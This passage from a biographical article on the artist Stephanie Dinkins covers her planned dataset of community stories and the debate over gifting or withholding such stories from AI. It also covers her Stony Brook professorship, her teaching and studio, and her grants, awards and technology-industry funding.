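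The planned dataset for training other models was not ready by spring 2026. In October 2025 Stony Brook reported that Dinkins was working with faculty and students in computer science and art to start turning the stories into an open dataset. In the March 2026 issue of Scientific American she still called this "the next step", and said she was starting to talk to computer scientists about making the stories widely usable without "denaturing" them. Nobody outside the project could yet have tested whether the stories improve another model. With the dataset, researchers could train one copy of a model on the stories, leave another unchanged, and ask people from the communities concerned to compare the two models' output without knowing which was which.

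Dinkins would also have to choose a license if she released the stories. She told people in Brooklyn that the stories were not for commercial use, and a license that kept that promise would bar the companies behind the most widely used models from using them. Allowing commercial use would let the stories reach those models, but on different terms from the ones she offered.

### Giving or withholding

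Dinkins argues publicly that communities should give AI systems their stories, a practice she calls "gifting". She reasons that people will build these systems with or without a community's help, and that the systems will describe the community either way. If the community contributes nothing, the descriptions will probably come from outsiders. She told Scientific American that she wants AI to know people "from the inside out", and wonders what would happen if training data matched the makeup of the world's population.

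Dinkins was already arguing for engagement in 2023. She told The Rockefeller Foundation that ChatGPT had changed her question from how to make systems recognize people to how to make people recognize what is possible. "How can criticism alone push the system to act differently?" she asked. She also thought companies were handling equity clumsily. For example, a total ban on a racial slur could stop a system from describing the history in which people used it.

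One objection is that gifts of data reward companies that already take it without asking. Dinkins accepts that companies do this, and when people tell her they are being exploited, she agrees ("which we are"). But she thinks staying out would leave the systems just as poorly informed. In 2022, Gandhi had asked more broadly whether surveillance through data collection and racial equity can coexist at all. She was not sure, but ended her review by choosing hope over denying people any agency.

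In September 2025, at the discussion transcribed in More Art's *Listen* (2025), two artists argued to Dinkins in person for withholding community knowledge from AI. One was Idris Brewster, who runs Kinfolk, an augmented-reality archive of Black and brown history. When Dinkins spoke of giving machines what communities know, Brewster asked, "But do they deserve to know?" He said researchers' eyes had lit up at a meeting he had just attended in Paris when he mentioned working with the Baldwin family's data, and he decided to hold it back. He also called ChatGPT's attempts at Patois very weird and described its use of people's data to mimic them as a form of "digital colonialism". This is a strong objection to gifting, because a system given more of a community's knowledge can also imitate that community better, and the community may get nothing in return.

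The other artist, Olivia McKayla Ross, had taught a class called Advanced Secret Keeping. Ross said that "if we cannot keep secrets from the dominant culture, it will kill us", and valued encryption because its protection depends on mathematics instead of trust in a company. Ross also doubted that machines could capture some of what Dinkins wants to give them. For example, "you good?" can mean completely different things among Black New Yorkers depending on the intonation.

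Dinkins said of the companies, "I don't think they deserve it, but I think I deserve it." She has tried living in other countries and always come back, so she wants to improve the place where she lives. She also believes that families like hers know things the nation needs to hear. But she admitted that she goes back and forth between thinking people should contribute and thinking they shouldn't "do this at all".

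Her reply explains why she wants better systems, but giving away stories will improve them only if the people who control them use the stories well. Refusal also has a practical weakness, because one person's silence doesn't stop a company from using what everyone else has posted. Brewster said his own family's genealogy was in a Facebook group.

Arte Fuse's *Building on What We Have*, a review of the container, treats giving a story as resistance to discriminatory AI, while Brewster and Ross try to resist by protecting what they know. A community could do some of both by training a small model on its own stories and keeping control of the model and the data. Brewster proposed a small language model in Paris and was told he would have a better chance of funding if he helped large ones. Dinkins also favors small models, but a community that kept its stories to itself would give up the wide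 distribution she now wants.

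## Stony Brook University, fellowships and honors

Some of Dinkins's work, such as a shipping container that collects strangers' stories, gives a gallery little to sell. She can work this way partly because Stony Brook, a public research university on Long Island, pays her a salary, and partly because foundations and companies have supported many of her projects. "My job in academia supports my art habit," she wrote in an essay for Doud and Charlton's *Out of Place* (2021), a collection by artists who teach.

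### The post and the Kusama chair

Dinkins didn't set out to teach, but she accepted a first teaching assignment and had a tenure-track job less than a year later. Her essay doesn't date either event, and the university's profiles of her don't give a starting year. She was at Stony Brook by 2014, when she came across Bina48 while showing robot videos to a class, and A Blade of Grass has a photograph from the university's 2015 faculty show.

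Biographies from 2017 and 2018 describe her subject as digital and interactive media, or as new media art and emerging technologies. In the essay, she lists video production, creative coding (writing programs to make art) and experimental media.

Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, lists Dinkins as an associate professor, while Stony Brook's research directory lists her as a full professor in the art department. The latest news in the Data & Society biography is about fellowships from 2018, so she was probably promoted after it was written.

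Her formal title is Yayoi Kusama Endowed Professor of Art, after the Japanese artist known for polka dots and mirrored rooms. An endowed professorship is funded by the income from a gift and usually named after the donor or someone the donor wants to honor. Stony Brook doesn't name the donor in its announcements, so the money may have come from Kusama or from someone else in her honor.

It is also unclear exactly when Dinkins took the chair. Biographies were using the title by 2020, and the electronics company LG (2023) used it when announcing a prize for her. The university did not formally install her until its annual ceremony on 25 October 2024. The interim president, McCormick (2024), had invited the whole campus in *Please Join Us October 25*. Eleven professors took part, and each received a medallion from a dean, according to Stony Brook University's *Philanthropists Honored, 11 Endowed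 Faculty Formally Installed in Investiture Ceremony* (2024). Most of the others work in science or medicine, and Dinkins was the only artist.

The university calls the post both a "chair" and a "professorship", which currently require different minimum gifts. Stony Brook University's *What Is an Endowment?* sets the minimum at $1.5 million for an endowed chair and $750,000 for an endowed professorship. If the university spends 4.5 percent of the gift each year, as it assumes, these amounts provide about $67,500 and $33,750 annually. The title used at the ceremony suggests the smaller amount, though the terms may have been different when the donor gave the money. Stony Brook University's *Endowed Faculty* describes such posts as providing salary, benefits and research expenses, but at the current minimum, the gift would pay for only part of a professor's salary.

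A more recent profile from the Vera List Center for Art and Politics at The New School in New York still lists Dinkins as holder of the chair. The profile is undated but describes her as a fellow of the center from 2025 to 2027.

### In the classroom

Dinkins's teaching is a lot like her workshops. She explains ideas in words that students already know and then tries to widen their vocabulary. She asks them to bring their cultures and their studies outside art into class. She thinks this matters most for students of color, who often learn to value dominant ideas above the ones they grew up with.

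In Dinkins's class critiques, students first describe the work in front of them, then move on to associations and questions. Dinkins doesn't connect this order to her early exhibition on Staten Island, where visitors saw only poverty in her photographs of Central America, but it would be a sensible response to that experience. Viewers who have to describe a picture before interpreting it are more likely to notice their own assumptions.

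She also encourages students to try things quickly, see what went wrong and try again. One of her mantras is "Done is better than perfect." Because art software changes so often, she values confidence in learning the next program more than mastery of the current one. This is her own account of her teaching, and her students might describe the classes differently.

When graduate students ask Dinkins how to get a teaching job, she tells them bluntly that the question is wrong-headed, because art schools produce far more graduates than there are posts. She advises them to find "a good side hustle" and make excellent work, since their work is what first gets them considered. Students often don't believe her until they have spent years looking for a full-time job. She got onto the tenure track quickly herself, which gives them some reason for doubt, but she is surely right about the odds.

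Dinkins likes academic life because it lets her work on her own timetable instead of the art market's. She also says she might have left art without the pressure to produce that came from Stony Brook, which expected her to exhibit a great deal before it would give her tenure and promotion. Her post still subjected her to other people's judgment, some of it hostile. Colleagues in her department challenged her work on Black communities and new technology, which she attributes to a lack of motivation or vision and to a canon that the work doesn't fit. The essay doesn't include their side. The university had given her the Kusama title by the time the essay came out.

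### The Future Histories Studio

Dinkins founded the Future Histories Studio, an arts research laboratory in the art department, with support from the Mellon Foundation. Stony Brook University's *About the Future Histories Studio* does not give a founding date or the size of the grant. The studio belongs to the Digital Inquiry, Speculation, Collaboration, and Optimism (DISCO) network, which began in April 2021, also with Mellon funding, and links laboratories at five public universities. Dinkins leads the network with Lisa Nakamura and Remi Yergeau at Michigan, André Brock at Georgia Tech, Rayvon Fouché at Purdue and Catherine Knight Steele at Maryland. They aim for a digital future without racism or discrimination against disabled people.

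Dinkins built her own career through residencies and now offers one at the studio. Besides her, the university lists only the artist-in-residence, Coleman Collins, and two graduate assistants, Josie Williams and Diana Zhu, who both hold DISCO fellowships. Collins, like Dinkins, attended the Whitney Museum's Independent Study Program, according to a biography from the Social Science Research Council.

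The studio's output is harder to identify. Stony Brook says its research areas include AI, robotics, blockchain (shared digital records that no single party controls) and bio-art, which uses living material, but doesn't name a finished project. In a University of Michigan report from about 2022 on talks by members of the network, Thomas quoted Dinkins asking, "how can we create datasets of care and generosity?" She had already asked the public much the same question through her app for donating images, and her later work with stories stored in DNA would count as bio-art. Either project could be connected to the studio, but the university's description doesn't credit the studio with them. The people the Mellon money supports are the clearest evidence of what it has done.

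### Grants and residencies, 2016 to 2022

A Blade of Grass's 2017 biography of Dinkins listed only arts and cultural organizations as her funders, such as the Joan Mitchell Foundation, the Puffin Foundation and the Trust for Mutual Understanding. Over the next five years she found many more backers, several with a direct interest in technology.

The most visible result of her 2016 residency at NEW INC came some years later with *Secret Garden*, because the residency made her eligible for the alumni residency at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecommunications company's research arm. According to LG, the Bell Labs support ran from 2019 to 2021. United States Artists, a nonprofit that gives fellowships to artists, lists Bell Labs and the Onassis Foundation as the work's commissioners.

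A Blade of Grass, a New York organization for socially engaged art, gave Dinkins a fellowship in 2017 for Project al-Khwarizmi, a series of workshops. It chose eight projects from 534 applicants, its largest pool up to then. Fellows received an unrestricted $20,000 in 2018 and in another year, so Dinkins probably received about the same.

She then spent 2017 and 2018 as a resident at Eyebeam, a New York nonprofit for artists who work with technology. In an interview from the residency, she said she wanted to make a "culturally attuned AI entity" with coders and local communities of color, and that it might combine three generations of a family. This became Not the Only One. Unlike most accounts of the piece, the interview dates from before it was made.

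The table lists her other main support from these years. Most of the dates come from LG's announcement and her profile at AI2050, a later funder.

| Year | Support | The funder, or what came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Soros Equality Fellowship | Philanthropy of the investor George Soros |
| 2018 | Sundance New Frontiers Story Lab | Sundance later premiered *Secret Garden* |
| About 2018 | Data & Society fellowship | Research institute on technology and society |
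| 2019 | Creative Capital grant | Nonprofit that funds artists' projects |
| 2020 | Berggruen Institute artist fellowship | Think tank that publishes Noema, where "Afro-now-ism" appeared |
| 2020 | Second Eyebeam fellowship | Eyebeam's program for artists working in journalism |
| 2021 | Onassis Foundation support | Co-commissioned *Secret Garden* |
| 2021 | United States Artists fellowship | Paid for by the Pritzker Pucker Family Foundation |
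| 2021–22 | FAIR support | Meta's AI research laboratory |
| 2022 | Sundance Artist of Practice Fellowship | Sundance Institute |
| 2022 | Bellagio Center residency | Time to work on turning photographs and stories into data |
| Undated | Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | University research institute |

In 2021 Dinkins also received one of five Knight Arts + Tech Fellowships. Each came with an unrestricted $50,000, according to the Knight Foundation's *2021 Knight Arts + Tech Fellowship*. Unrestricted money is good for artists because they can spend it on rent, equipment or time to think. But it's hard to tell which of Dinkins's works the grant paid for unless she says so herself.

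Stephanie Pereira, one of the three outside experts who helped choose the Knight fellows, was at the time the director of NEW INC, where Dinkins had been a resident. This fits Dinkins's own observation that her opportunities often lead back to people she met at residencies, though it isn't evidence of favoritism. Art that uses new technology is a small field, so a long list of awards in it reflects fewer independent judgments than it may seem to.

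### Recognition since 2023

In May 2023 the Guggenheim Museum in New York and LG gave Dinkins the first LG Guggenheim Award, which came with an unrestricted $100,000. The jurors were the curators Legacy Russell, Tina Rivers Ryan, Nat Trotman and Xiaoyu Weng and the artist Anicka Yi. Ryan worked at the Buffalo AKG Art Museum, which had shown Dinkins's work the year before.

The jury praised Dinkins for exploring machine learning based "not in extraction but in engagement", and for advocating openness about AI among the communities it is most likely to harm. It singled out her use of family structures, oral histories and small amounts of data. It also credited her works with the claim that changing things locally lets people imagine new technological systems "at a global scale". The earlier points describe her practice accurately. The last is about imagination and doesn't show that a family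 chatbot changed how companies build AI.

LG's announcement said that Dinkins had been making art for more than twenty years. She had been working on AI for about nine years, but The Art Newspaper (2023) wrote that her career covered twenty years of research into the social effects of AI.

Later in 2023, *Time* put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. South Shore Press' *Stephanie Dinkins explores AI's societal impact at Stony Brook University's Spotlight Talk*, a notice for a campus talk in October 2024, attributes the choice to her artwork Not the Only One. If that is right, *Time* was presumably honoring the argument behind the artwork, which often fails to answer the questions it is asked.

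The largest sum may have come from AI2050, a program that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt conceived with James Manyika. Its fellows imagine that AI has turned out well by 2050 and work on what would have made that possible. Dinkins was one of seven Senior Fellows chosen in 2023, along with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy that ran the program, set aside up to $7 million for the seven. An equal split would be up to $1 million each, but Schmidt Futures did not publish individual amounts. Schmidt Sciences, which has since announced further fellows, says the program funds people for two years.

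In her AI2050 project, New AI Narratives, Dinkins uses research through art to rethink the stories people tell about what is valuable in civilization and who gets to contribute to it. The project description includes plans for collaborative research and gatherings across disciplines, but no particular artwork or dataset. AI2050's project page lists one result, a "community perspective" from 2024. The project shares much of its subject with the Brooklyn container of 2025. More Art, which commissioned the container, introduced Dinkins as an AI2050 fellow, so the fellowship may have supported some of the thinking behind that work.

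In 2025 Dinkins also received a Collider Fellowship from Lincoln Center for the Performing Arts in Manhattan and the Vera List Center's Jane Lombard Fellowship, which runs until 2027. The Vera List Center nominated her for its Jane Lombard Prize for Art and Social Justice, which went to Rosana Paulino in October 2025. The center's page on the fellowship features Conversations with Bina48, which Dinkins began in 2014, and lists an essay about it by Neta Bomani. The center's "Matter of Intelligence" forum on 9 and 10 October 2026 included a session for conversations with the fellows.

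### Money from the technology industry

Dinkins criticizes the narrow group that controls AI, and some of her money comes from that group or from people who became rich in it. Nokia Bell Labs co-commissioned *Secret Garden*. Meta supported her through its AI laboratory and sponsored her Queens exhibition. LG paid for the Guggenheim prize, and AI2050 depends on money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Knight fellowship is a weaker example because the foundation supplied the money, though a Google manager helped choose the fellows.

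Dinkins has said little in public about accepting the prize. In LG's announcement she gave conventional thanks to the company and the museum for supporting artists who use technology "to foster positive change". Her remarks about whether companies deserve people's stories concern data, not whether an artist should take the companies' money.

In 2017, before she received any of the technology-company support listed here, Dinkins was already teaching people at Recess to look for ways to use algorithms to their own advantage. This counts against the simple claim that such funding made her more willing to work with the industry. *Secret Garden* is also an unlikely project for a telecommunications company to fund if it wanted flattery, since one of the speakers is a woman on a slave ship. Funding can have subtler effects, such as allowing some projects to be made while others remain proposals,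 and a list of finished works can't show those effects. Her salary gives her some protection, because she could turn down a company's grant and still pay her rent.
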